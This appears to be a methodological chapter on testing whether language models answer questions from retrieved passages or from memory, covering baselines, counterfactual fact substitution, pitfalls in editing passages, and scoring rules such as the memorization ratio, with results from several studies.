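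*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) found much less suppression. The F1 score (a measure of answer accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.068 lower than without context, and two of the six models showed no suppression. The context was a substituted section of a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, so the two results are not directly comparable. They suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model, the instruction and the kind of text, and that a tester should measure it for her own system.

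Retrieval systems can cause the same loss in ordinary use. GPT-3 answered 10% of questions correctly on its own but incorrectly when Mallen and colleagues gave it the top paragraph from a search. The paragraph contained the answer for only 14% of those questions, compared with 42% of all questions.

### An unrelated passage as a second baseline

The remedy is to measure the answer's probability under two baselines, one with no passage and one with an unrelated passage u of similar length and format. The second score is

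log p(Y | c, X) − log p(Y | u, X)

and it exceeds the first by log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | u, X), which is the amount by which an unrelated text suppresses the answer.

In an invented example, a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.97 with the right passage, 0.90 with no passage and 0.45 with a page about Norwegian railways. The right passage scores 0.075 against the empty prompt and 0.77 against the railway page. The first score estimates what the user would lose without retrieval, and the second estimates what she would lose if retrieval returned the wrong page, which is often the more realistic failure for a working search system.

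A relevant passage may raise the probability of "Berlin" by stating the answer, or only by helping the model recall it, as the truncated articles did in Calderon and colleagues' study. The higher score therefore does not prove that the model got "Berlin" from the passage.

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, say that a good system should give the same response with a random, irrelevant passage as with no passage, whether that response is a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. If these two baselines agree, the tester can use either one, but if they disagree, she should report both.

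The choice of unrelated passage also affects the result. Shaier and colleagues cite earlier work in which irrelevant passages interfered most when they shared a general topic with the question. An on-topic passage is therefore a harder test, but it may reveal the answer. An article on Berlin's night-life would be a poor baseline for the question about Germany's capital, because it puts the word "Berlin" in the prompt. A tester can use both a random passage and an on-topic one, after checking that the on-topic passage doesn't contain the answer.

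### Reporting known and unknown questions separately

Once the questions are sorted, each group needs its own average. Suppose the earlier invented scores for Berlin and Oslo are typical, so that passages score 0.075 on average for known questions and 3.88 for unknown ones. A model that knows a share k of the answers then has an overall average of

0.075k + 3.88(1 − k)

The passage's average effect is 1.60 for a model that already knows 60% of the answers and 0.65 for one that knows 85%. Passages therefore seem to matter about two and a half times as much to the first model. But the two models behave identically on the questions they can answer without the passage, and also on those they can't, so the whole difference comes from how many answers each already knows.

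The overall average can even rank two models in the opposite order to their ranking within each group. If the second model scored 0.10 on known questions and 4.5 on unknown ones, it would be more sensitive to the passage than the first model in both groups, yet its overall average would be 0.76, less than half the first model's. This reversal can also happen when a tester compares a small model with a large one, or two datasets of different difficulty. Shaier and colleagues note that most evaluations use the whole dataset without separating known from unknown questions.

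Sorting errors also affect the averages. If the model actually knows a tenth of the questions in the unknown group, that group's average falls from 3.88 to 3.50. Each model also has its own groups, so two models' unknown questions may differ in difficulty. The fairest comparison uses the questions that both models know and those that neither knows.

Deleting the passage reveals little about questions the model can already answer, but dropping those questions biases the sample. The remaining questions are mostly about obscure subjects, and they become more obscure as models improve. Calderon and colleagues found that recall for popular facts was often more than 25 percentage points higher than for rare ones, even in models that had stored nearly all of both. A conclusion from the remaining questions may not apply to the famous people and places that many users ask about.

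The passages also differ between known and unknown questions. Brink, Boer and Ulmer trained simple classifiers to separate their known and unknown examples using only the text. The classifiers reached F1 scores of about 0.65 to 0.67, where guessing would give roughly 0.5. Known examples tended to contain general words such as "countries" and "nationalities", and unknown ones phrases such as "born in". A difference in scores between the groups may therefore partly reflect the kind of text, so the tester should compare known and unknown questions of the same type and similar popularity.

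The report should include the questions the model answers correctly without the passage but mark their low scores as uninformative, because the closed-book test can't show whether the model used its memory or the passage.

### Sorting first and attributing second

Xu and Durrett (2021) start with this kind of sorting in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*. They studied a BART model that others had fine-tuned to summarise news articles. For each token in a summary, they checked whether the model needed the article to produce it.

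In the first stage, Xu and Durrett compared three predictions for the next token, all made with the summary so far. One came from the summarising model with the full article, one from the same model with no article, and one from the original BART, before it learned to summarise, also with no article. They measured the distance between two predictions by adding up the absolute differences in probability over every possible token, which gives 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with no overlap. They classed the token as language-model-like if both predictions without the article lay within 0.5 of the one with it, and as dependent on the article if both lay further away.

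On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 17.6% of the tokens were language-model-like and 69.6% depended on the article. One summary mentioned David Cameron and Sadiq Khan. After "Sadiq", the model gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 with or without the article. After "David", it gave "Cameron" 0.99 with the article but 0.01 without it.

Another 4.6% of the tokens matched only one of the two models run without the article, which suggested where the memorized content came from. Some matched only the original BART, and Xu and Durrett suspected that BART had seen the test articles in training. They found about 4.5% of the test examples from their other dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, in a public collection of web text similar to BART's training data.

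In the second stage, and not before, they looked for the words in the article that accounted for a token, and only for tokens that depended on the article. Masking the whole article had already shown that these tokens needed it, so a low score for one word could not mean that the model would have produced the token from memory alone, but it could mean that the article had repeated the clue. For example, showing the model only the word "minister" raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90, but masking that word in the full article left the probability at 0.99.

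The first stage also has limits. A summariser given no article receives input unlike anything in its training, though Xu and Durrett found that the model still performed well. They chose the 0.5 boundary by inspection, and report that its exact position made little difference because most tokens fell near the corners or edges of the map. More importantly, they claim only that the summary so far was enough to predict a language-model-like token. They accept that the full model may have produced the token in some other way, so "Khan" could still have come from the article.

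## Replacing the fact in the passage with a false one

If a tester changes "Khan" to "Patel" throughout the article in Xu and Durrett's example, a model that copies the surname will write "Patel", and a model that recalls it will still write "Khan". The output therefore shows whether the model followed the article or its memory. Deletion can't show this here because both lead to the same word.

In counterfactual substitution, the tester replaces a fact in the passage (the original value) with a false one (the substituted value) and asks the question again. This creates a knowledge conflict, in which the passage contradicts the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues contrast this with deleting the passage, which removes its support from every candidate answer at once, so the model never has to choose between them.

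In the earlier invented example, the passage about Berlin had an ablation score of only 0.075. If we edit that passage to name Hamburg as the capital and the model follows it, the probability of "Berlin" might fall from 0.97 to 0.05. The change in log-probability is then log(0.97/0.05), or 2.97, about forty times the ablation score. Memory no longer keeps the score small, because a contradicting passage can push the probability of "Berlin" far below what the model would give it without any passage. If the probability falls only to 0.94, the model has relied on its memory instead of the passage.

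The test needs only the model's printed answer, so it also works on commercial models whose providers do not release probabilities. But the model must know the original value. A model that has never learned the capital of Germany has no remembered answer that conflicts with the edited passage, so it will usually repeat "Hamburg". This does not show how it handles facts it knows. The tester should therefore get the closed-book answers first.

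### From a question to an edited passage

Later tests mostly build on a procedure that Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) described in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one of their examples, the question is who the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage says the country declared war on Germany in April 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked again, and the model still answered "Germany".

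The tester first chooses a question whose answer appears in the passages. Longpre and colleagues started from the correct answers supplied with a public dataset. They ran a program that recognises names, dates and numbers in text, matched each one to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept the questions whose answer was a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a place. Abbas and colleagues instead let the model respond normally, then looked for a number that appeared in both its response and the retrieved passages.

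A tester who picks a number from the model's response and changes it in the passage can examine whatever the model wrote, but the number may be incidental to the question. Asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, one model named the actor, Jerry Reed, and added that the film came out in 1977. Changing 1977 to 1952 in the passage could show where the model got the year, but not where it got the actor's name. Many responses contain no suitable number. Abbas and colleagues found one in 542 to 613 of 800 responses to short factual questions, depending on the model, but in only 132 of 800 long explanations and 174 of 800 lists of names.

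Next, the tester replaces the original value with a false one everywhere it occurs and asks the question again with the same prompt and settings. Abbas and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the same input always produces the same response and any difference must come from the edit. They drew each false year at random, by default 18 to 40 years from the true one, and recorded the draw so that others could repeat it.

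An answer is contextual if it gives the substituted value, parametric if it gives the original value, and undetermined if it gives neither, or both without a clear choice. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage. Otherwise, a wrong answer after the edit might show only that the question was too hard for the model.

### Four kinds of replacement

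Longpre and colleagues compared four rules for choosing the new value. The table shows each rule applied to a passage about Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven. The researchers graded 80 to 100 examples for each rule, and the last two columns give the results. "Fluent" is the percentage of replacements that fitted the sentence grammatically. "Correct" is the percentage of edited passages from which a reader picked out the new value as the answer.

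| Replacement | Example | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited passage) | Saint Peter | 98 | 91 |
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86 | 80 |
| Entity of the same type from the dataset | Mary Quant | 84 | 82 |
| Entity of the same type, chosen by popularity | John Wayne | 98 | 87 |
| Entity of a different type | the United Nations | 16 | not graded |

The basic test replaces the answer in the passage with an entity of the same type, drawn from the correct answers to other questions in the dataset. The replacement is therefore the right kind of answer, and its only flaw should be that it is false. But human graders found the substituted value in 82% of these passages, so when a model gives some other answer, the problem is sometimes in the edited passage.

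Choosing the replacement by popularity tests whether a model accepts a famous name more readily than an obscure one. Longpre and colleagues sorted the people in Wikidata into five equal groups by monthly Wikipedia page views and made five versions of each question, each with a replacement from a different group. On questions close to the model's training data, the more popular the replacement, the more often the model repeated it. On less familiar questions, popularity was a much weaker predictor of whether the model repeated the replacement. A tester who compares two models should therefore give both the same replacements.

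Replacing a person with an organisation or a date deliberately produces nonsense, such as the United Nations guarding the gates in the passage about heaven. This tests whether a model disregards obviously wrong text, which may be the right response.

The alias swap serves as a control because it changes the words of the passage but not the fact. Both "Saint Peter" and "Simon Peter" count as correct, so any other answer must come from the editing and not from a knowledge conflict. The models gave some other answer at least 15% of the time, although they had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these answers and found that 16 were forms of the original answer that their strict matching had rejected. If that proportion is typical, the edit alone caused about 9% of answers to be wrong. A tester who sees undetermined answers after a false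 substitution should compare their rate with this background rate before attributing them to the conflict.

### Building edited questions in bulk

Because a program can do all of this, researchers have produced large sets of edited questions. One set made with the method of Longpre and colleagues is NQ-Swap, which has about 4,000 items according to *AdaCAD* (2024). In *DisentQA* (2022), Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues used the same method to train models to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory.

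Neeman and colleagues started from Natural Questions, which pairs questions people typed into Google with Wikipedia passages. They kept the 35% of items that had both a short answer and a passage containing it. This left 85,540 training questions, but only 30,653 of them, about 36%, could have the answer replaced with another of the same type, mainly because the answer had to be a named entity. They made another 7,698 edited items for validation and 1,365 for testing. Each test question appeared in four versions, with the original passage, the edited passage, an unrelated passage and no passage. The correct answer "from memory" was the same in all four. The correct answer "from the passage" was the original value for the original passage, the substituted value for the edited passage, and "unanswerable" for the other two versions.

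Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) worked on a larger scale in *Faithfulness-QA*, editing the passages for 99,094 of 174,640 questions from the public collections SQuAD and TriviaQA. To find replacements, they ran a recognition program over 19,035 SQuAD passages and collected 76,953 different entities (names, dates and numbers) of eight types. For each question, they looked for a recognised entity that matched the answer, contained it, lay inside it or overlapped it by at least half. They then drew a replacement of the same type, trying up to five times to find one between 0.3 and 3 times the original's length, and replaced every occurrence of the original with it.

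Each edited passage then had to pass six filters:

- The new value appears in the edited passage.
- The edited passage differs from the original.
- The edited passage has at least 50 characters.
- The new value did not appear in the original passage.
- The original value occurred no more than ten times.
- The new value has at least two characters.

Most of the losses came earlier in the process. Of the 75,546 questions the program discarded, it found no matching entity for 64%, no passage for 18% and no suitable replacement for 16%.

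None of the six filters checks that the original answer is gone from the passage. Ju and colleagues checked this in a separate audit of 200 items and found no remaining original answers, but all 200 items came from SQuAD. One of their three printed examples, from TriviaQA, suggests the problem does occur. The question is which island group uses the rufiyaa as its currency, and the program replaced "Maldives" with "Sri Lanka". In the printed extract from the edited passage, the rufiyaa is still described as the currency of the Maldives. Either the table shows the wrong text or the program missed a mention. The matching rules could cause such a miss, because if the program recognises and replaces a longer name that contains the answer, the short name can remain elsewhere. A model that reads this passage correctly would answer "Maldives", and the test would count its answer as coming from memory.

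Ju and colleagues had not yet tested any model on the dataset. An AI agent carried out the project, from the idea to the draft of the paper, under human supervision. Anyone who uses the dataset should first search the passages for the original answers.

### When the passage still gives the answer away

Removing every copy of the original value may still not be enough. Take the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and marked its fiftieth anniversary in 1982." The question is when the bridge opened, and the tester changes 1932 to 1947:

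"The bridge opened in 1947 and marked its fiftieth anniversary in 1982."

If the model answers "1932", the test labels the answer parametric, meaning that it came from the model's memory. But a model with no memory of the bridge could also get 1932 from the edited passage, by subtracting 50 from 1982, the year of the 50th anniversary, and using the result instead of the false date.

If the tester changes a bridge's opening date from 1932 to 1947, a sentence that puts its fiftieth anniversary in 1982 also has to change. She can move the anniversary to 1997, or keep 1982 and make it the thirty-fifth. Moving the anniversary suits a passage with several dates, because adding 15 years to all of them preserves the intervals between them. A sentence such as "Construction had begun nine years earlier" needs no change, because it is relative to the opening date. But if the passage says the bridge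 opened "in the year Franklin Roosevelt first won the presidency", she has to rewrite or remove that clause, because it still identifies the year as 1932. If she removes it, she should also remove it from the unedited version, so that the two versions differ only in the fact she is testing.

Sometimes the rest of the passage still identifies the original value, but only with the help of outside knowledge. One of Neeman and colleagues' training examples asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The edited passage reads "Brazil borders with seven countries: Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Moldova, Russia and Belarus." The list fits only Ukraine, but a model can infer that only if it has learned some geography. If it answers "Ukraine", it has used its memory, but with better clues than in the closed-book test, because the question names two of the neighbours and the passage adds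 five more.

A tester can't remove every clue to the original answer without making the passage irrelevant. An edited passage that credits John Locke with the Pietà and the Sistine Chapel ceiling still describes Michelangelo. Such clues matter mainly when they appear in the passage but not in the question, because the model would have had any clues in the question anyway.

The tester can find both kinds of clue by running the closed-book test that removes only the statement of the answer on the edited prompt, and measuring the probability of the original value. If the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.30 when it sees the question alone but 0.85 when it also sees the sentence about the anniversary, that sentence is giving the answer away or helping the model recall it, and the passage needs more editing.

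### Other names for the same thing

Searching for a single string misses other forms of the same name. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), one of the researchers read 200 edited passages and graded them as fluent, borderline or broken. In one borderline passage, the program had replaced a person's full name but left the surname "Shula" later in the text. In another, "(NBC)" still followed the replacement for "National Broadcasting Company". Twenty-six passages were broken, for example because an anatomical term had replaced a building.

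Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, replaced the stated answer in 682 passages. Replacing only the exact wording of the answer would have left another form of it in about a third of the items. For example, "Catholicism" also appeared as "Catholic" 164 times, "Judaism" as "Jewish" 70 times and "BBC" as "British Broadcasting Corporation" 14 times.

They searched the passages for possible variants and removed false matches by hand, such as "interface" for "Intel". They then replaced the longest forms first, because replacing "Jew" before "Jewish" would have left a stray "ish". They also gave each new value matching forms, so that "a devout Catholic" became "a devout Jain" and not "a devout Jainism". Before running anything, they checked that no new value already appeared in any passage or among the answers. This ruled out Zurich, which three passages mentioned.

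Some datasets replace even less. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that steer how models use their context, creates conflicts by substituting the answer in passages from Natural Questions. According to Ho and colleagues, it changes only the first mention. They examined 320 cases in which three models did not adopt the substituted value, and found that the true answer was still readable in the passage in 149 of them. The share in the full dataset is probably lower, because they examined only cases where the substitution had failed to change the model's answer.

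Ho and colleagues then added an instruction to follow the document, choosing the wording that worked best for each model. The table shows how often the models gave the substituted value.

| Model | True answer gone | True answer still readable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 37% |

All three models followed the edit much less often when the passage still contained the true answer. Ho and colleagues call this a different task, because the model has to choose between two statements in the same passage. If it picks the true one, that choice may depend as much on the passage as on the model's memory.

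A partly edited place name can cause the same confusion. In another dataset that Ho and colleagues used, a passage for a question about where the Cleveland International Film Festival takes place refers to "the city of Ear, Ohio". The answer "Ohio" is both correct and faithful to the passage, so it doesn't show whether the model used the passage. Ju and colleagues' program moved the actor David Soul's birthplace to "Amritsar, Illinois" and renamed a baseball team "the Amritsar White Sox", but both phrases still point to Chicago.

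A tester can catch more of these clues by having a language model find them. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) prompts a model to list every entity that bears on a claim and then replace each with a different one of the same type. But replacing every entity can change too much. In the paper's worked example, the claim concerns American air strikes in Yemen in spring 2025, and the replacements turn "March 2025" into "March 2026" and "Yemen" into "Oman". The changed passage describes a different event and no longer contradicts the claim. The tester should change whatever identifies the answer but leave the subject of the question alone.

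### Other passages, titles and the question

Retrieval systems usually supply several passages, and if the true answer remains in any of them, the model can still read it there. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) studied a model that read 100 retrieved passages at once. On Natural Questions, the answer appeared in an average of 16.7 of them. When Chen and colleagues replaced it in every passage where it appeared, the model gave the original answer only about 2% of the time.

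The researchers then left one passage unedited, the one the model gave the most attention (a measure of how heavily it weights each part of the input). The model gave the original answer to 41% of the questions and the substituted answer to 33%. With three passages unedited, the figures were 69% and 12%. A tester who overlooked that one passage would have concluded that the model answered from memory twenty times as often as it did. Overlooking a passage that the model barely uses would distort the result less. Editing a random quarter of the passages that contained the answer changed about 8% of the model's answers, while editing the quarter that ranked highest changed about 30%.

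Abbas and colleagues found a similar leak in their own experiment. Their program edited the text of each passage but not its title. The text of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might therefore give the year as 2029, while a model could still read "2016" in the title. The test would label that answer parametric, although the model had taken it from the context.

Abbas and colleagues discovered the problem when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. The judges disagreed with the labels on 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of those disagreements came from unedited titles. Abbas and colleagues then checked all the answers that the program had labelled parametric. For 31% to 95% of them, depending on the model and dataset, the true value was still visible in a title or the question.

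They corrected the program to edit titles as well, and to discard any case where the value appears in the question, because the model could repeat the value from there and the tester can't change the question without asking something else. The rate of parametric answers fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. By this estimate, more than half of Qwen's parametric labels and nearly a third of Llama's were wrong. These shares are approximate because the corrected test covers a slightly different set of questions.

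The leak had also made the results look more consistent than they were. Before the correction, the rates for five combinations of model and dataset were all between 12% and 22%, which Abbas and colleagues at first took for a stable finding. The corrected rates ranged from 2.4% to 15.7%. These may still be somewhat too high, because the program replaces only the value itself, and an anniversary or a person's age elsewhere in the passages could still reveal the original year.

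### Errors in finding and replacing the value

Abbas and colleagues' program also treated numbers as strings of characters, which led to three kinds of error:

- It looked for the original value anywhere in the new answer, so it found "1982" inside "1982-83" and counted the answer as parametric.
- It split numbers at the comma, and so took "000" from "4,000" as the value to test.
- It recognised a number as a year only between 1600 and 2029, and multiplied anything else by some factor. The Seljuk Empire began in 1037, and the edited passages moved this to 1866, which is about 1.8 times the original. The same factor would turn the year 1500 into 2700.

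For Qwen2.5-7B, these errors affected 25 of the 426 answers that the program could classify, including three of the 35 it had labelled parametric. Excluding those answers lowers the parametric rate from 8.2% to 8.0%. The title leak mattered far more because it affected so many passages and always pushed the result in the same direction. The string errors could matter more in a dataset with many sums of money, sports seasons or medieval dates. A program that first works out whether a number is a year, a quantity or a range would avoid the errors in all three cases.

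### A checklist for a complete edit

1. Check that the passage states the answer to the question being asked. Ho and colleagues found passages meant to give a person a false mother tongue that described only a language the person had mastered.
2. Check that the question does not contain the original value.
3. Ask the question without any passage, and confirm that the model gives the original value and does not already give the substituted one.
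4. List every form of the original value in the prompt, including surnames, initials, adjectives, abbreviations, numbers written as words and ranges.
5. Choose a new value of the same kind that is false, appears nowhere in the original passages and is not another correct answer.
6. Replace the longest forms first, match whole words and numbers, and adjust the grammar.
7. Make the change in every passage, as well as in titles, captions, file names and any worked examples in the prompt.
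8. Look for statements that imply the original value, such as anniversaries, ages, totals, neighbouring places and events of the same year. Change them to agree with the new value, or remove them from both versions.
9. Search the finished prompt for every form on the list. Then delete the edited statement and see whether the remaining text makes the original value more probable than it was with no passage.
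10. Run an alias swap on the same passages to measure how many answers change because of the editing alone.
11. Read a sample of the edited passages and the model's answers. Ho and colleagues found three kinds of fault this way that three rounds of automatic screening had missed.

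## Scoring the answers to edited passages

Before counting the answers, the tester labels each one as contextual, parametric or undetermined. Some answers fit none of these labels well. If the passage names Hamburg as the capital of Germany, the model may write, "The passage gives Hamburg, but this looks like a mistake, because the capital is Berlin." Here the model repeats the passage's claim but disputes it, so both the passage and the model's memory have shaped the answer. The tester must still choose one of the three labels, and for some models this choice matters more than any other scoring decision.

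Most testers assign the labels with a program that searches the answer for the two values, which can miss variants of a name. A language model can recognise the variants, but according to *Task Matters* (2025), such judges may be systematically biased by their parametric knowledge. For example, a judge that knows Berlin is the capital of Germany may mark "Hamburg" as an error, even though the model faithfully repeated the edited passage. Giving the judge both values and asking which one the answer asserts is safer than asking whether the answer is right.

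### The memorization ratio

Longpre and colleagues reduced the labels to one number:

memorization ratio = original-value answers / (original-value answers + substituted-value answers)

If 100 answers include 20 with the original value, 50 with the substituted value and 30 with neither, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

The main models were versions of T5, an earlier Google language model, fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not come up in fine-tuning, so much of the "memory" in this experiment was what the model had just learned from the same questions. The ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion on the fine-tuning questions. Training on less relevant passages raised it too, presumably because the model learned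 that the passage often lacked the answer. Adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio on the fine-tuning questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

These 2021 figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant answers from memory, because nobody fine-tuned it on the test questions. But researchers still use the scoring rule. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) edits passages to contradict facts that a model states correctly without context, then counts an answer as "context" if it matches the edited value and as "prior" if it matches the original.

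The ratio leaves out undetermined answers, so it can look excellent even when the model is doing badly. Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that answers by copying a span of words from the passage. Its ratio was close to zero, as expected, because the edit had removed the original value from the text. But at least 15% of its answers to questions it had answered correctly before the edit gave neither the original value nor its replacement. Testers should therefore report the undetermined share beside the ratio.

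Some undetermined answers are labelling errors. Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers from the T5 model that matched neither value after a same-type replacement. Three were variants of the original value, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and five were variants of the substituted one, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". A better matching program would have labelled these eight correctly. Nineteen others were invented and appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, after an edit changed "The Crazy Chicken" to "Chile", the model answered that "El Pollo Loco" means "the oiled bird".

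### Comparing the probabilities of the two values

Where the model's probabilities are available, a tester can compare the two values directly instead of labelling the printed answer. With v for the original value, v′ for the substituted one and C′ for the edited passages, the score is

log p(v′ | C′, X) − log p(v | C′, X)

A positive score means the model favours the passage's value. If "Hamburg" has a probability of 0.60 and "Berlin" 0.30, the score is log(0.60/0.30), or about 0.69. The score also shows how strong the preference is, and it works even if the model begins its answer with a long preamble or runs out of space before reaching the value.

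But this score compares only two answers, and the model may give a third a higher probability. If "Hamburg" has a probability of 0.02 and "Berlin" 0.01, the score is again 0.69, although the model will almost certainly print something else. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and scored the results both by comparing probabilities and by checking the printed answer. The correlation between the two methods was about 0.98 for how often models gave the remembered capital, but only about 0.73 for the capital stated in the prompt, mainly because the printed answer was sometimes a third one.

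Name length also affects the score, because a name of several tokens tends to have a lower probability than a name of one. The tester can reduce this problem by computing the same difference without any passage and reporting the change. If "Hamburg" has a probability of 0.001 and "Berlin" 0.90 when the model is given only the question, the difference is −6.80, and the edited passage moved the model's preference about 7.5 nats towards Hamburg.

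### The unedited passage as a control

A tester needs the unedited passage as a control, as results from Neeman and colleagues show. They gave an ordinary T5 model with 11 billion parameters the same 1,365 questions with original and with edited passages. The model failed on 20.7% of the questions with the original passages and 33.2% with the edited ones, where the substituted value counted as correct. A tester who ran only the edited condition might blame memory for the whole 33.2%.

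The edit therefore lowered accuracy by a net 12.5 percentage points. The model answered 79.3% of the questions correctly before the edit, so it must have got at least 12.5/79.3, or about 16%, of those wrong afterwards. The true share is higher if some questions went from wrong to right. Finding it requires comparing the two answers to each question, as Longpre and colleagues did.

Even when measured this way, a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model answered from memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia extracts with fictitious ones and adjusted the questions to match. All nine models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions whose answers the replacements had changed. But when a model failed, it rarely gave the original answer. The familiar names in the original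 extracts may have made the reasoning easier without giving the model the answer. Detecting answers from memory therefore requires checking which value the model gave, not only whether accuracy fell.

The tester still needs the closed-book answers. Fouilhé and colleagues found that several small models almost never gave the correct author of a book when the prompt named a false one. But the same models could not name any of the authors correctly without the false statement, so the result doesn't show that they followed the prompt over what they knew.

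Abbas and colleagues edited only values that appeared in both the model's original answer and the passages. Their rates therefore cover only claims that the passages could have supplied, and exclude anything else the model stated from memory.

### Rates in six open models

Abbas and colleagues asked each model 800 factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question and two worked examples showing how to cite them. Five of the models are from the Qwen2.5 family, so the researchers could vary size while keeping the developer and general training approach the same. The table gives parametric answers as a share of all answers labelled contextual or parametric.

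| Model | Parameters (billions) | Parametric / decided | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 6 / 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 27 / 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 38 / 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 35 / 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 56 / 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 70 / 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4 |

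For Qwen2.5-7B, 35 answers repeated the original value after the edit and 391 gave the substituted one, so the rate is 35/426, or 8.2%. This rate is also called the memorization ratio. The intervals reflect the uncertainty from the limited number of answers, but not from the choice of false values, which the researchers drew only once.

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The evidence for this rise comes mostly from those two models, since the intervals for the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models overlap. Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so the developer's choices matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

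A larger model may give more parametric answers because it relies more on memory, or because it has memorized more of the answers. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of its claims, and 13.2% of these were parametric. The rate was 2.9% for the 205 claims where it could not. A model with the same rates in each group that could produce 80% of the values without passages, instead of about half, would have an overall rate of 0.8 × 13.2 + 0.2 × 2.9, or 11.1%. Greater knowledge alone could therefore explain much of the difference between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

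The rate for Qwen2.5-7B also rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite, so it makes more citable claims that could be wrong. The rate was 9.1% with one retrieved passage and 7.7% with ten, a difference within chance variation. The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one.

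For two other kinds of question, the counts are too small to support much of a conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B gave parametric answers in 4 of 89 decided cases when it wrote long explanations and in 3 of 124 when it wrote lists.

### What the undecided answers can hide

Between 19% and 24% of the answers in this experiment were undetermined, and the rates above ignore them. If u is the undecided share and r the rate among the decided answers, the parametric share of all answers lies between

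r(1 − u) and r(1 − u) + u

The lower limit is the share if none of the undecided answers came from memory, and the upper limit is the share if all of them did. With r = 8.2% and u = 20%, the share lies between 6.6% and 26.6%. For Qwen2.5-14B, about 125 of roughly 545 answers were undecided, so the range is 10% to 33%. The two ranges overlap so much that the undecided answers could in principle erase or reverse the difference between the models.

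The upper limits are unlikely to be right, because an answer that never mentions the original value is weak evidence that the model recalled it. But the undecided answers may well differ from the rest. Longpre and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its answers before and after the edit. On questions from the fine-tuning set, confidence fell in 87% of cases where the new answer gave neither value, 70% where it gave the substituted value and 63% where it gave the original. The conflict seems to lower the model's confidence most often in the cases that the ratio omits.

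The share of undecided answers can also differ greatly between models. Jeripity Venkata had five models first answer a question and then read a sentence contradicting their answer. DeepSeek V3 gave neither value 25.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% to 5.9% for the other four. Jeripity Venkata therefore repeated the main analysis, of whether models resist more on famous subjects, with these answers scored as parametric, then as contextual, then as a separate class. For four of the five models, the conclusion held under all three scorings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it held only when these answers were scored as contextual. Any tester can run this check without collecting new answers.

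### Answers that dispute the passage

When the passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the date as 20 December 2029, with a note that the dates in its sources seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as disputing the passage if it contained the original value, the substituted value and an objection to the source. The three smallest models produced no such answers, Qwen2.5-7B produced one and Llama-3.1-8B five. Qwen2.5-14B produced 140, a quarter of all its answers.

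Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual because each one asserts the substituted value. The table shows how that decision affects the rate for Qwen2.5-14B. The first two figures are theirs, and the third is calculated from their counts.

| Disputed answers count as | Parametric / decided | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 56 / 420 | 13.3% |
| Neither (left out) | 56 / 280 | 20.0% |
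| Parametric | 196 / 420 | 46.7% |

The 14-billion-parameter model's rate is about 1.6 times or more than five times that of the 7-billion one, depending on the row. Each decision is defensible, since the reported date came from the passage but the model must have used its memory to object to it. A separate class for disputed answers avoids the problem and also identifies what may be the most useful reply a user could get.

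The same ambiguity affected the check on the labels. Three graduate students, none of them an author of the paper, each judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. The program had labeled half of the answers contextual and half parametric, but the students saw only the question, the passages and the answer, and the edited value was not marked. Their majority verdict matched the program's label for 96 of the 116 answers that could be compared, or 82.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.658, where 1 is perfect agreement. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, 75% to 81% of the time.

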